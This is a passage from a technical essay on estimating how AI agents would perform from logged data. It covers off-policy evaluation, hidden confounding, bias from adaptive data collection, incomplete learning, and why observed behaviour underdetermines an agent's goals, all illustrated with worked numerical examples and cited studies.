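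In the example, patched small faults get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, rewrites for large faults get 1/0.5 = 2, and the other cases get 0. The estimate is (432 × 1.25 + 120 × 2) / 1,000 = 78%. This estimate doesn't require a model of what makes a repair succeed, but the propensities have to be correct.

Outcome modelling works the other way round. The analyst fits a model q(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action in each situation, and then averages

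Σₐ π(a | x)·q(x, a)

over the recorded situations. This needs no propensities, but the model has to be right.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct its errors. For each case it computes

Σₐ π(a | x)·q(x, a) + w·(Y − q(x, a))

and averages the results. If the model is right, the errors Y − q average out to zero whatever the weights are. If the propensities are right, the second term removes the model's bias. Suppose one analyst's model ignores the size of the fault, and another assumes that the agent tossed a fair coin every time:

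| Outcome model | Propensities | Modelling alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| ignores fault size | right | 70.4% | 78% | 78% |
| right | assumed to be 50% | 78% | 110.4% | 78% |
| ignores fault size | assumed to be 50% | 70.4% | 110.4% | 84.4% |

A success rate of 110% at least warns the analyst that something is wrong. The 84.4% gives no such warning.

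An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Rawat simulated a programme of home visits to families, with 16 decisions per family and 500 families per log. The true value of the target policy was about 5.7. The doubly robust estimate had a typical error of 0.76 when the outcome model and the propensities were both correct, 0.78 when only the outcome model was wrong, and 6.4 when only the propensities were wrong. The wrong outcome model without weights was off by only 0.41. Its estimate was biased, but weighting added more error through noise than it removed by correcting the bias.

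### When the logging policy never tried the action

All three methods require overlap, which means that the logging policy has some chance of taking any action the target policy might take in the same situation. In symbols, μ(a | x) must be above zero wherever π(a | x) is.

Suppose the old agent had never rewritten a function for a large fault. Plain weighting would then estimate an overall success rate of 54%, because it would count all 400 large faults as failures. Self-normalised weighting, a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, would give 90%, because it would ignore the large faults. An outcome model would extrapolate. Rewriting lowers success on small faults by 10 points, so a simple additive model, which assumes the same drop for large faults, would predict 20% for large faults and 62% overall. The data are compatible with any overall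 success rate from 54% to 94%.

Weak overlap is almost as bad. If the agent had rewritten for 1% of large faults, the log would contain about four such cases, each with a weight of 100. Each success among them would raise the estimate by 10 points.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes a coefficient that measures how well a dataset covers the situations a target policy would reach. When this coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the old policy without further assumptions.

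### Long sequences

An agent that takes many steps needs a weight for the whole sequence, which is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose the logging policy picks each of two actions half the time, and the target policy picks them 90% and 10% of the time. The weight at each step is then 1.8 or 0.2, and its mean square is

(1.8² + 0.2²) / 2 = 1.64

Over 20 steps, the mean squared weight is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000. Dividing the number of records by this gives the effective sample size, which is roughly how many records from the target policy would be equally informative. For 100,000 records, the effective sample size is about five.

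This is because hardly any of the records resemble what the target policy would produce. A typical record has the target policy's most probable action in 10 of its 20 steps, and a weight of about 0.00004. Only about 20 records in 100,000 have that action in at least 18 steps, and those 20 account for two thirds of the total weight.

Small policy changes are much easier to evaluate. If the target policy picks the two actions 60% and 40% of the time, the mean squared weight is 1.04 per step and 2.2 over 20 steps. 100,000 records then have an effective sample size of about 46,000.

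The log may not show how bad the problem is. Rawat calculated the exact variance of the weights in the home-visit simulation as 2.8 for 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64 steps. Estimates from 100,000 simulated records gave a lower variance for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance increases with the number of steps. Records with enormous weights were so rare that none appeared in the sample.

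Some refinements help a little. If rewards arrive along the way, each one needs to be multiplied only by the weights up to that point. An analyst who mainly wants to avoid deploying a bad policy can also cap the weights. If outcomes are never negative, capping can only lower the expected estimate, so the estimate minus an allowance for chance is still a valid lower bound on the policy's value.

### What a simpler world would buy

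Much larger gains require an assumption about the environment. In a Markov system, the current recorded state contains everything about the past that affects the future. The analyst can then replace the product of all earlier weights with a single ratio, which compares how often each policy reaches that state. The weight for a reward at one step becomes

[d_π(s) / d_μ(s)] · [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)]

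where d is the probability of being in state s at that step. This is marginalised importance weighting. In the two-action example, if each reward depended only on the action at that step, 100,000 records would be worth about 61,000 for each reward.

Model-based methods simulate the target policy step by step, as the g-formula does, but only have to learn how each state and action lead to the next state. They use no weights, but the model has to be right, and small errors can build up over a long simulation.

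For 64 steps and 500 records, Rawat's simulation gave these typical errors, relative to the true value:

| Method | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| Learned model of the system | 3% |
| Marginalised weighting | 13% |
| Self-normalised weighting | 29% |
| Doubly robust | 124% |
| Weighting each reward by the steps before it | 206% |
| Weighting whole records | 285% |

This is close to a best case for the first two methods, because the simulated system was Markov with only five states and the learned model had the right form.

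Even a suitable method can give an inconclusive answer on real data. Rawat describes how Liao and colleagues applied one to records from 37 people in HeartSteps, a trial in which a phone app suggested physical activity at random moments. They compared several rules for sending suggestions. Sending them only at home or work seemed to add about 55 steps per half hour compared with sending none, but the 95% confidence interval included zero.

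An analyst can make the Markov assumption true for a language-model agent by treating the agent's whole context as the state. But the context contains the entire history, so the probability of reaching it under each policy includes the probability of every earlier choice. The ratio of those probabilities is the same product of weights as before, and the gain disappears. A shorter summary of the context restores the gain only if nothing it omits matters later.

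### Hidden confounders

An agent that always patched would succeed in 66% of cases, and one that always rewrote would succeed in 72%. If nobody had recorded the size of the faults, weighting, modelling and the doubly robust estimator would all instead return the raw success rates in the log, which are 72.4% for patching (492 of 680 cases) and 67.5% for rewriting (216 of 320). Agreement between the three methods would therefore not be evidence that their estimates were right.

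Rawat credits Kallus and Zhou (2020) with the general result for sequences of decisions. Outcome models estimate what happens when an action is observed, not what would happen if it were set, as in the engine-replacement example. Weighting fails because the propensity given the recorded state differs from the one the logging policy used.

One response is to report a range. The agent patched 680 of the 1,000 faults and succeeded on 492. The other 320 might all have failed or all have succeeded if patched, so always patching would succeed in between 49.2% and 81.2% of cases. The range is wide because it is calculated without any assumptions about the hidden factor.

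To narrow it, the analyst can limit how strongly the hidden factor influenced the choice. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a standard limit of this kind, the marginal sensitivity model. Let e be the propensity given what the log contains, and eᵤ the propensity given the hidden factor as well. The model assumes that

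1/Γ ≤ [e / (1 − e)] / [eᵤ / (1 − eᵤ)] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the odds of patching were 4 to 1 for small faults, 1 to 1 for large ones and 2.125 to 1 overall, so the smallest Γ that fits the truth is 2.125. These are the resulting ranges:

| Assumption | Always patch | Always rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Γ = 1 | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Γ = 2.125 | 62.4% to 77.0% | 43.2% to 79.2% |
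| No limit | 49.2% to 81.2% | 21.6% to 89.6% |
| Truth | 66% | 72% |

The two ranges overlap once Γ exceeds about 1.18, so even mild hidden confounding would undermine the log's evidence that patching is better.

These bounds are sharp, meaning that the assumption allows no narrower ones. A looser calculation lets each patched case's weight vary between its limits, without requiring the weights to add up to the 1,000 cases they stand for, and rescales afterwards. It gives 61.5% to 81.1% for always patching. Hess and colleagues say that Kallus and Zhou's earlier method for learning policies under this model does not give sharp bounds and relies on an unstable numerical search for the worst case. Hess and colleagues derive a formula for the sharp bound and an estimator with the lowest possible variance among unbiased ones. Their method handles any number of distinct actions, but only a single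 decision.

No amount of data reveals Γ, because it describes how the choice depended on something nobody recorded. Hess and colleagues leave the value of Γ to expert judgement or rules of thumb.

The bounds can become useless when there are many decisions. Rawat reports that Namkoong and colleagues (2020) studied medical examples in which hidden confounding affected either one decision or all of them. Some conclusions held up for Γ above 5 when one decision was confounded, but the bounds stopped being informative at a Γ of around 1.5 when every decision was. Kallus and Zhou's 2020 bounds for long sequences avoid this by assuming that the hidden factor's value depends on the current state but not on the past. That assumption would suit random interruptions better than the difficulty of a coding task, which usually lasts until the task is done.

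### Proxies for what nobody recorded

Sometimes the log contains clues to the hidden factor. Suppose users write long complaints about 80% of large faults and 20% of small ones. Treating complaint length as if it were fault size would remove only part of the bias. Proxy methods instead look for a bridge function h, which assigns a number to each kind of complaint so that the average of h for each fault size equals the success rate of patching:

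0.8·h(short) + 0.2·h(long) = 0.9 for small faults

0.2·h(short) + 0.8·h(long) = 0.3 for large faults

The solution is h(short) = 1.1 and h(long) = 0.1. The first value can exceed 1 because h is not itself a success rate. Complaints are long in 44% of all cases, so the average of h is 0.56 × 1.1 + 0.44 × 0.1 = 66%, which is the true success rate of always patching.

The analyst can't write down those two equations without knowing the fault sizes, but can use a second clue, such as the number of files involved. The analyst splits the patched cases into those with few files and those with many, and chooses h so that its average in each group equals that group's observed success rate. This again gives two equations for two unknowns.

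This works only if the agent's choice does not affect the first clue, and the second clue is connected to success and to the first clue only through fault size. Both clues must also vary enough with the hidden factor, a condition called completeness. For example, a clue with two values can't stand in for a hidden factor with ten. These conditions can't be confirmed from the log, because they all involve a variable it does not contain.

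Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, extend the idea to long sequences of decisions. They use the previous observation and action as one of the two clues, so the analyst needs to find only the other. Rawat describes a sepsis treatment simulation by Bennett and Kallus in which a proxy method ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of the tests where standard estimators failed.

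### Does a full log rule out confounding?

A language-model agent seems to escape the problem of hidden confounders. As noted earlier, a log of its full context contains everything behind its next action except a random draw. If that draw has nothing to do with the task, then for any hidden factor U

μ(a | context, U) = μ(a | context)

The developer can also compute the propensities instead of estimating them. This full-context argument is an inference from how these systems run, not an experimental finding.

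The argument is sound but leaves out overlap. Developers often run models at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word. The logging policy then has no randomness, so its log contains no cases of it acting differently in the same context. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) collected their logs this way in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, using two versions of the prompt to add some variety.

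Ordinary random sampling is of limited help because the agent makes a choice at every token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two versions of a model are so similar that the mean squared weight per token is 1.01. Over 2,000 tokens, this compounds to about 440 million. Much of that comes from differences in wording that don't affect the task. An analyst can avoid these by adding up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to the same command, but calculating that sum exactly is rarely feasible.

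Long contexts almost never repeat, but this matters less for weighting than for the other methods. The weight for a case uses the probabilities of one action in one context, so the analyst doesn't have to find a second case like it. To fit an outcome model or estimate propensities from the log, the analyst does have to group similar contexts. If the grouping ignores something that influenced both the choice and the result, such as the size of a fault, confounding returns. A doubly robust estimator can combine a crude summary of the context in its outcome model with exact propensities in its weights. The crude summary then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

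Outsiders are in a weaker position than developers because they may not see the system prompt, the model's reasoning or any probabilities. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recreated this situation in the video game Pong. A skilled player could see the whole screen, but the program learning from its games could not see the opponent. The player aimed for the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the log than they were. Standard learning methods failed to learn an effective policy from these games. The proposed method assumes the worst possible result whenever the recorded action differs from the one under consideration, much like the widest bounds above. It did better than the standard method in twelve games altered in this way.

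The recorded action may also be wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides between patching, which succeeds 90% of the time, and rewriting, which succeeds 60% of the time. If the log swaps the labels in 10% of cases, the apparent success rates are 87% and 63%, and the difference shrinks from 30 points to 24. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) shows how to correct for such errors by using what happened next as evidence of the true action. The method requires the recording error, the reward and the next state to be independent of one another, given the true action and the current state.

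With agents, the mismatch can arise between the text a model writes and the command that software extracts from it. In Liu and colleagues' logs, one shopping agent wrote two commands joined as one. The logs contain both the text and the command that the software executed. Either can serve as the action, as long as the propensities are for the same one and the software doesn't change.

When a developer has complete logs and random sampling, the full-context argument rules out hidden confounding in the agent's own choices. But the importance weights are still enormous on any long task, unless the new policy differs from the old one at only a few steps.

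### A simulator for language-model agents

Liu and colleagues try to avoid the weights by training a world model, a simulator that learns from logs how the environment responds. The simulator condenses each observation into 64 numbers. After each action, it generates the next observation by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages. An adapter converts the generated observation into a form the agent can read, and the agent acts again. This continues until the simulator predicts that the task is over.

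They tested the simulator on four tasks: answering questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), doing science experiments in a text-based world (ScienceWorld), doing household chores in another (ALFWorld), and online shopping (WebShop). The logs contained 256 to 744 runs by other models or other versions of the same agent. Each agent under evaluation came in five variants, which took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. The researchers also ran every variant in the real environment, and compared the true ranking with the predicted one. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse:

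| Method | Mean over six comparisons | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.48 | 0 |
| Fitted Q evaluation (an outcome model fitted step by step) | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct outcome model | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The weighting methods were unlikely to work because the weights spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude. They also used each model's ordinary sampling probabilities, but the logs were made at temperature zero, where the true propensities were different.

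The averages make the evidence for the world model look stronger than it is. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five variants, and the 95% interval for one of the ALFWorld comparisons runs from −0.91 to 1.00. The simulator for that comparison had learned from 256 runs, of which about nine succeeded. The variants also differed mainly in how randomly they acted. If agents that act more randomly do worse, as one would expect, anyone could rank the variants correctly without a simulator. On HotpotQA, the simulator represents whether the agent searched, looked something up or finished, but not what it searched for.

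The paper is also wrong to conclude that the method can reproduce the target policy's runs exactly while leaving out the logging policy's probabilities. Suppose the logging policy picks one of two actions 90% of the time and the target policy picks each half the time. Leaving out the logging probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.5 against 0.1 × 0.5, which is still a 90:10 split. In the simulator, the agent chooses its own actions, so the error affects only the environment's responses. Responses get more weight if they lead to situations where the agent's later actions are likely ones. A real website's pages don't depend on what the agent is likely to do later, so the simulated success rates could be too high or too low even when the ranking is right. However, turning this weighting off made the rankings worse in a small test, especially on WebShop, where the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.30.

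Liu and colleagues note that their main results concern rankings rather than absolute success rates, and that errors can build up from one simulated step to the next. They suggest using the simulator to rank candidates, then doing a few real runs with the best ones or those hardest to tell apart.

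## Data gathered by an agent that is still learning

If the logs are complete and the propensities are known, no hidden confounder can distort the comparison between an agent's actions. An average taken from such a log can still be biased if earlier results determined what the agent tried next.

Suppose a coding agent has two debugging tools, A and B, and each fixes half of all bugs. The agent tries each tool once. On a third bug it uses whichever tool did better, and tosses a coin if they tied. Four equally likely things can happen on the first two bugs:

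| Tool A | Tool B | Chance that A gets the third bug | A's average success rate at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| works | fails | 100% | 0.75 |
| works | works | 50% | 0.875 |
| fails | fails | 50% | 0.125 |
| fails | works | 0% | 0 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, although the tool's true success rate is 0.5. Tool B's recorded success rate is too low by the same amount.

On average, a second try moves a tool's recorded success rate closer to its true rate, from 1 to 0.75 or from 0 to 0.25. But the agent gives a second try to 75% of the tools that worked the first time and only 25% of those that failed. It therefore corrects overestimates more often than underestimates.

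The individual results are unbiased. Over thousands of such agents, tool A would average 1.5 tries and 0.75 successes, and dividing total successes by total tries gives 0.5. The bias arises when each agent divides its successes by its number of tries, because that number depended on the successes.

This downward bias doesn't always cancel when someone compares the tools. Under this procedure, a tool with success rate p has an expected record of p − p(1 − p)/4. If one tool fixes 90% of bugs and the other 50%, their expected records are 0.8775 and 0.4375, so the gap averages 44 percentage points instead of 40. A developer who reports only the record of whichever tool finished ahead overestimates the success rate on average. With two tools that each fix half of all bugs, the reported record averages 0.6875.

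### The general result

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the expected average is never above the true mean, for any option and any fixed number of rounds, if the procedure meets two conditions:

- If it would pick an option with a given average, it would also pick that option with a higher one, other things being equal.
- When it passes over an option, that option's results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

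The bias is zero only if an option's results don't affect how often the procedure tries it. With just two options, this condition is enough.

Many standard learning rules meet both conditions, including the greedy rule, which always picks the option with the best average so far, and Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the current probability that it is best. An agent that went back to whichever option had done worse would violate the first condition, and its records in the three-bug example would average 0.5625.

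### Why more data may not rescue the interval

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula assumes the number of tries was fixed beforehand.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a trial with a million outcomes and two equally good options. A fair coin chose between the options for the first half. Whichever option had the higher average then got 90% of the second half. With noise of variance 1, each option's average is biased low by about 0.00027, and its typical error is about 0.0015. A trial a hundred times as long would divide both numbers by ten, so the bias would still be about 18% of the typical error.

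In this mild case, the ordinary interval still contains the true value 95% of the time, but the misses are lopsided. If an option was behind at the halfway point, its interval lies entirely below the true value in about 4.9% of trials and entirely above it in about 0.1%. In a harder test by Hadad and colleagues, with three options and a version of Thompson sampling, ordinary intervals missed the true value far too often when the options were equal or nearly equal.

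Equally good options are a problem because the agent has no reason to settle on the same one every time. It may favour A in one run and B in the next, however long the runs are. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) builds on a condition from 1982, called stability, under which ordinary confidence intervals are valid in large samples, and states it for a general linear model. For a simple choice between options, stability means that the number of times the agent tries each one settles close to a value that doesn't depend on chance. According to *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025), some methods with the best possible worst-case losses are unstable.

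### Repairs and their costs

If the agent chose at random with known probabilities, importance weighting removes the bias, but it doesn't restore the bell-shaped distribution that the ordinary confidence interval assumes. In the million-outcome trial, the weighted estimate for an option is about twice as spread out in runs where that option fell behind, because each of its later outcomes gets a weight of 10.

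Hadad and colleagues therefore add a second set of weights. In the simplest version, the estimate is

Σ hₜ·Γₜ / Σ hₜ, with hₜ = √eₜ

where eₜ is the option's propensity in round t and Γₜ is the doubly robust score for that round. The later outcomes of a neglected option then count about 3.2 times instead of 10. Every round contributes equally to the variance, and the estimate divided by its standard error follows a bell curve in large samples.

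This rules out a greedy agent, whose propensities are often zero. Propensities may shrink over time, but only slowly, so the agent has to try poor options more often than the most efficient learners would. Even so, in some simulations the worst option got only about 50 of 100,000 tries, and the method gave roughly correct intervals. The analyst also has to fix the length of the experiment in advance.

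Another repair is a confidence sequence, an interval that is valid at every stopping time. An ordinary 95% interval, checked after each fifth of the data, excludes the true value at least once in about 14% of experiments. A confidence sequence keeps the chance of ever excluding it below 5%, however often the analyst looks. It also remains valid when the agent drops options after unlucky results, because the guarantee covers every possible number of tries at once.

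*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple formula for outcomes between 0 and 1. After n tries, the interval extends on either side of the average by

√(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

where δ is the allowed chance of error. With δ at 5% and 1,000 tries, this comes to 0.095. The ordinary interval for a success rate near one half extends by 0.031, and the confidence sequence needs about 12,000 tries to match it. Tighter formulas exist, but Hadad and colleagues also found confidence sequences often wide. In return, the analyst needs no propensities and can study an agent that never randomises.

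The developer can also reserve a share of tasks and pick the tool for each by coin flip. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 bugs, one tool fixes 80% and the other 60%, and the developer reserves 10% of the bugs. About 500 of them go to the worse tool, so about 100 fewer get fixed than if the better tool had handled them all. The reserved bugs alone give an ordinary 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 points either side of the 20-point gap.

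The analyst has to keep those bugs separate or use weights like those of Hadad and colleagues, because mixing them into a plain average brings the bias back. In the million-outcome trial, the average for the option that was behind was biased even though that option still got 10% of the second half at random.

Developers who control the learning rule can change it instead. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) modifies Thompson sampling to stabilize the number of times each action is tried, so that ordinary confidence intervals are valid.

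### Adaptive tests of language models

Evaluators of AI models also adapt, stopping when a result looks clear or choosing the next question based on the answers so far.

*AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses confidence sequences to evaluate agents that play games with hidden information, such as card games. The evaluator corrects each hand's payoff to reduce noise and stops once the interval is narrow enough. *AV-AIVAT* reports that evaluation needs 74 times fewer hands. Error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so cutting the noise to about a ninth would be enough to achieve this.

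The guarantee requires the agent and its opponents to stay fixed. If the agent learned from the hands, its expected payoff would change during the test, so the interval would have no single value to contain.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) lets the evaluator choose which benchmark question to ask next and uses a doubly robust estimate of the new model's score. The outcome model uses earlier models' answers to predict how the new model will do on each question, and the propensity is the probability of asking that question. The evaluator sets this probability, so poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

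On some of Hsu and Shekhar's synthetic datasets, picking questions uniformly at random narrowed the interval faster than the adaptive rules did. A rule that concentrates on a few questions rarely picks the others, so an answer to one of those gets a large weight, and the interval has to be wider to allow for it.

### Learning that stops too soon

An agent that acts on a biased record may never collect the data that would correct that record. Suppose one tool fixes 80% of bugs and another fixes 60%, and a greedy agent tries each once. In 12% of runs (0.2 × 0.6), the better tool fails and the worse one works. The better tool's observed success rate is then zero, and the other tool's can never fall that low, so the agent never tries the better tool again. A coding agent that keeps notes on what has worked and always follows them could make the same mistake.

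This is called incomplete learning, and it can happen even if the agent keeps getting new data. In an example from Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, a seller offers a price p to one customer after another and knows that one of two demand curves is true:

| | Sensitive customers | Less sensitive customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a sale | 1.4 − 0.9p | 0.8 − 0.3p |
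| Best price | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Average revenue per customer at the best price | 0.544 | 0.533 |
| Average revenue per customer at a price of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The seller starts with even odds, always charges the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer, and updates the odds by Bayes' rule. If q is the probability the seller gives to the less sensitive curve, the price is

(1.4 − 0.6q) / (1.8 − 1.2q)

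When q is 2/3, this price is exactly 1. Both curves then give a 50% chance of a sale, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes q. The seller charges 1 forever and loses 6% or 8% of the possible revenue.

The seller can also start at another value of q and still end up at 2/3. At q = 0.5 the price is 0.92, and a refusal raises q to 0.53. At q = 0.65 the price is 0.99, and a refusal raises q only to 0.653. The steps shrink as q approaches 2/3, and Harrison and colleagues prove that q never crosses it.

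If customers are in fact less sensitive, q can never reach 1, so the seller always gets stuck. If they are sensitive, q ends at either 0 or 2/3. The seller's expected final belief has to equal the starting belief, so, writing P for the chance of getting stuck in this case,

0.5 = 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 × P

which gives P = 0.5. Overall, this seller gets stuck three times out of four. Unlike the adaptive controllers that drift into a burst, the seller has no violent swing to expose the error, and the sales match the forecasts.

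A controller that always acts as if its latest least-squares estimate were correct can fail to reach the right setting, though researchers once hoped that it would get there on its own. Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated such a controller and found that it converged to the right setting. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, gave a counterexample in which the actions can settle at the edge of the allowed range.

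Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, show that learning can stall without such an edge. In their simulation, the output is the action times a coefficient of 2.5, plus noise, and the controller sets the action to its estimate of the coefficient minus 1. When the estimate is 1, the action is zero, so the output is pure noise and can't correct the estimate. In 20% of 2,000 runs, the estimate settled at 1 and was still there after 30,000 steps.

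Small experiments are enough to get the seller unstuck. Harrison and colleagues measured losses in units of the average profit from one customer at the best price. The original policy lost about 27 units over 500 customers, and its losses kept growing in proportion to the number of customers. Keeping the price at least 0.2 away from 1 limited the total loss to about 7 units, even over 10,000 customers. Charging 0.5 whenever q came within 0.3 of 2/3 lost about 4 units over 2,000 customers.

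A seller loses more revenue while learning when the possible demand curves aren't limited to two. For a straight demand curve with unknown slope and height, *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) shows that the smallest achievable loss grows with the square root of the number of periods. Over a hundred times as many periods, the loss grows tenfold, whereas it grows a hundredfold for a seller stuck at a wrong price. The method in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) comes close to this minimum by excluding a slowly shrinking range of prices around the average of past prices.

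The same problem can arise in software that buys advertising. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes an online retail agent that stops learning about clicks once it plans to bid zero. A single positive bid provides information about clicks again, so this agent needs less forced experimentation than the seller does.

Planning ahead only partly protects an agent from this kind of trap. The economist McLennan studied agents that, like Feldbaum's optimal controller, take the value of experiments into account. If a short-sighted agent can fall into such a trap, so can one that plans ahead but gives future rewards little enough weight.

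## What an agent's behaviour reveals about the agent

Most of the methods so far estimate the effects of actions. They treat the policy that chose the actions as a complication or as already known. Developers also want to understand the policy itself, and any goals and beliefs behind it, so they can predict what an agent will do in untested situations.

### The behavioural illusion

Experimental psychologists often vary a stimulus, measure the response, and treat the curve linking the two as a property of the organism. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that this curve often describes the organism's surroundings instead, and called the mistake a behavioural illusion.

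In the symbols used for the heated room, let y be what the organism senses, u its action and v the stimulus that the experimenter varies:

y = g(u) + v

u = f(y)

Here f is the organism's rule for acting, and g is the effect of its actions on what it senses. If its actions had no such effect, u would equal f(v), and the curve would reveal f. But suppose the organism acts to keep y at a preferred value y*, and does this almost perfectly. Then g(u) + v is almost exactly y*, so

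u = g⁻¹(y* − v)

The rule f has dropped out. Apart from y*, the curve contains only g, which belongs to the environment.

The thermostat example shows how good the control has to be. With no outside signal, the thermostat adds k/(1 + b·k) kilowatts of heat for each degree the weather would otherwise cool the room. The product b·k is called the loop gain.

| Effect of heat (b) | Strength of feedback (k) | Loop gain | Extra kilowatts per degree of cold weather |
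| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Doubling the strength of the feedback, as in the top two rows, changes the response by less than 2%, while halving the effect of the heat, as in the third row, nearly doubles it. An analyst who wants the thermostat's rule here gets roughly 1/b, which is a property of the heater, much as an analyst who wanted the heater's effect could get −1/k, a property of the thermostat.

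Powers gives the example of a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When a bug crosses its view, the bird turns its head by almost exactly the angle the bug moves. The angles match because turning the head by one degree shifts the image on the retina as far as moving the bug by one degree, so the bird can keep the image still only by turning as far as the bug moves. The match doesn't show that a finely calibrated chain of nerves and muscles converts each position of the image into the right turn of the head. If the head follows the bug perfectly, the image stays still and gives such a chain nothing to convert. The bird's nervous system could respond unevenly, or differently from day to day, and a plot of head angle against bug angle would look the same as long as the bird kept the image nearly still.

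The same reasoning covers an animal that gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If it keeps its food supply at a rate y*, it must press at a rate of n·y*. It therefore presses faster when each pellet requires more presses, and stops when free pellets arrive at the rate y*. Powers reports that both predictions match what experimenters had observed. An experiment like this reveals little about the animal beyond the value of y* and the fact that it controls its food supply.

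### The tracking experiments

Powers also tested the idea on people. Each person moved a control stick to keep a bar of light level with a mark on a screen. The bar's position was the sum of the stick's position and a smooth random disturbance, which the person could not see directly. In runs of about a minute, practised subjects kept the bar's typical error to about 2% of full scale. Simulations that fitted the data had a loop gain of about −30 or stronger, which Powers writes as negative because the action opposes the error. At a gain of −30, the formula for perfect control is off by about 3%.

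The stick's correlation with the invisible disturbance was usually above 0.99, while its correlation with the bar, the only thing the person could see, was usually below 0.1. Kennaway's simulated integral controller showed the same pattern.

Powers then changed the software so that the stick had up to three times as much effect near the edges of its range as at the centre. The curve relating the stick to the disturbance changed to match the inverse of the new function. The subjects controlled the bar as accurately as before, and most noticed no difference. A psychologist who saw only the two curves might have concluded that the subjects had begun to respond differently.

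The experiments did reveal what each person was trying to do. In one, the screen showed four bars, each with its own disturbance, and the stick moved all four. The person chose one bar to hold steady. Powers could tell which bar it was by comparing how much each bar moved with how much it would have moved if the stick and the disturbances were unrelated. When cardboard covered the chosen bar, the person could no longer hold it steady, while covering the others made no difference. People could also control less obvious things, such as the gap between two bars or the angle that three of them formed.

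The illusion would also arise with some AI agents. Suppose an agent adds and removes servers to keep a website's response time constant, and each server can handle 100 requests a second. As traffic rises from 1,000 to 1,500 requests a second, the agent goes from 10 servers to 15. Any other agent that held the response time steady would do the same, whatever reasoning it used.

Powers concluded that the basis of experimental psychology breaks down for organisms like this. That conclusion holds only under certain conditions, including strong control and slow disturbances. In the bottom two rows of the thermostat's table, where control is weak, doubling k raises the response by a third, so the response does carry information about the thermostat. A sudden jolt to the bar would also reveal the person's reaction time and any tendency to overcorrect, and Powers explicitly leaves such fast responses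 to engineering psychology.

The illusion also requires the response to affect the stimulus. Someone who answers a question on a screen does not change the question, and neither does a language model taking a multiple-choice exam, although Powers thought it impossible, in normal circumstances, to find behaviour that does not affect what the organism senses. The illusion matters most for agents that keep correcting errors as they work. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from practised subjects doing variations on one simple task, and Powers does not report how many people took part.

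### Many goals, one policy

The illusion hides an agent's rule for acting. There is also a more general argument that behaviour does not determine an agent's goals and beliefs. An agent's records cover only the situations that its policy reached. Many combinations of goals and beliefs would have produced the same policy in those situations but may lead to different behaviour in others, so the records are not enough to predict what the agent will do in a new situation.

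*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the claim about coverage with two small game-playing agents trained to collect a reward in a square room. During training, the reward could be anywhere in the room for the first agent, but only in the southern part for the second. With the reward in the south, both collected it about 99% of the time. When the researchers moved it to the north, the first still succeeded 98.5% of the time and the second only 23%. The experiment also shows that researchers aren't limited to the records they are given, because a developer with a simulator can put an agent in situations it would never have reached by itself, though not in all of them.

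Beliefs and goals are hard to separate because choices often depend only on a combination of the two. Suppose a coding agent runs a test, at a cost of 2, whenever the chance of a bug times the harm it would do is greater than 2:

| | Chance of a bug, in the agent's view | Harm of a bug, in the agent's view | Expected harm | Expected harm if the agent learns that the chance is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
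| Agent A | 10% | 30 | 3 (tests) | 6 (tests) |
| Agent B | 50% | 6 | 3 (tests) | 1.2 (skips the test) |

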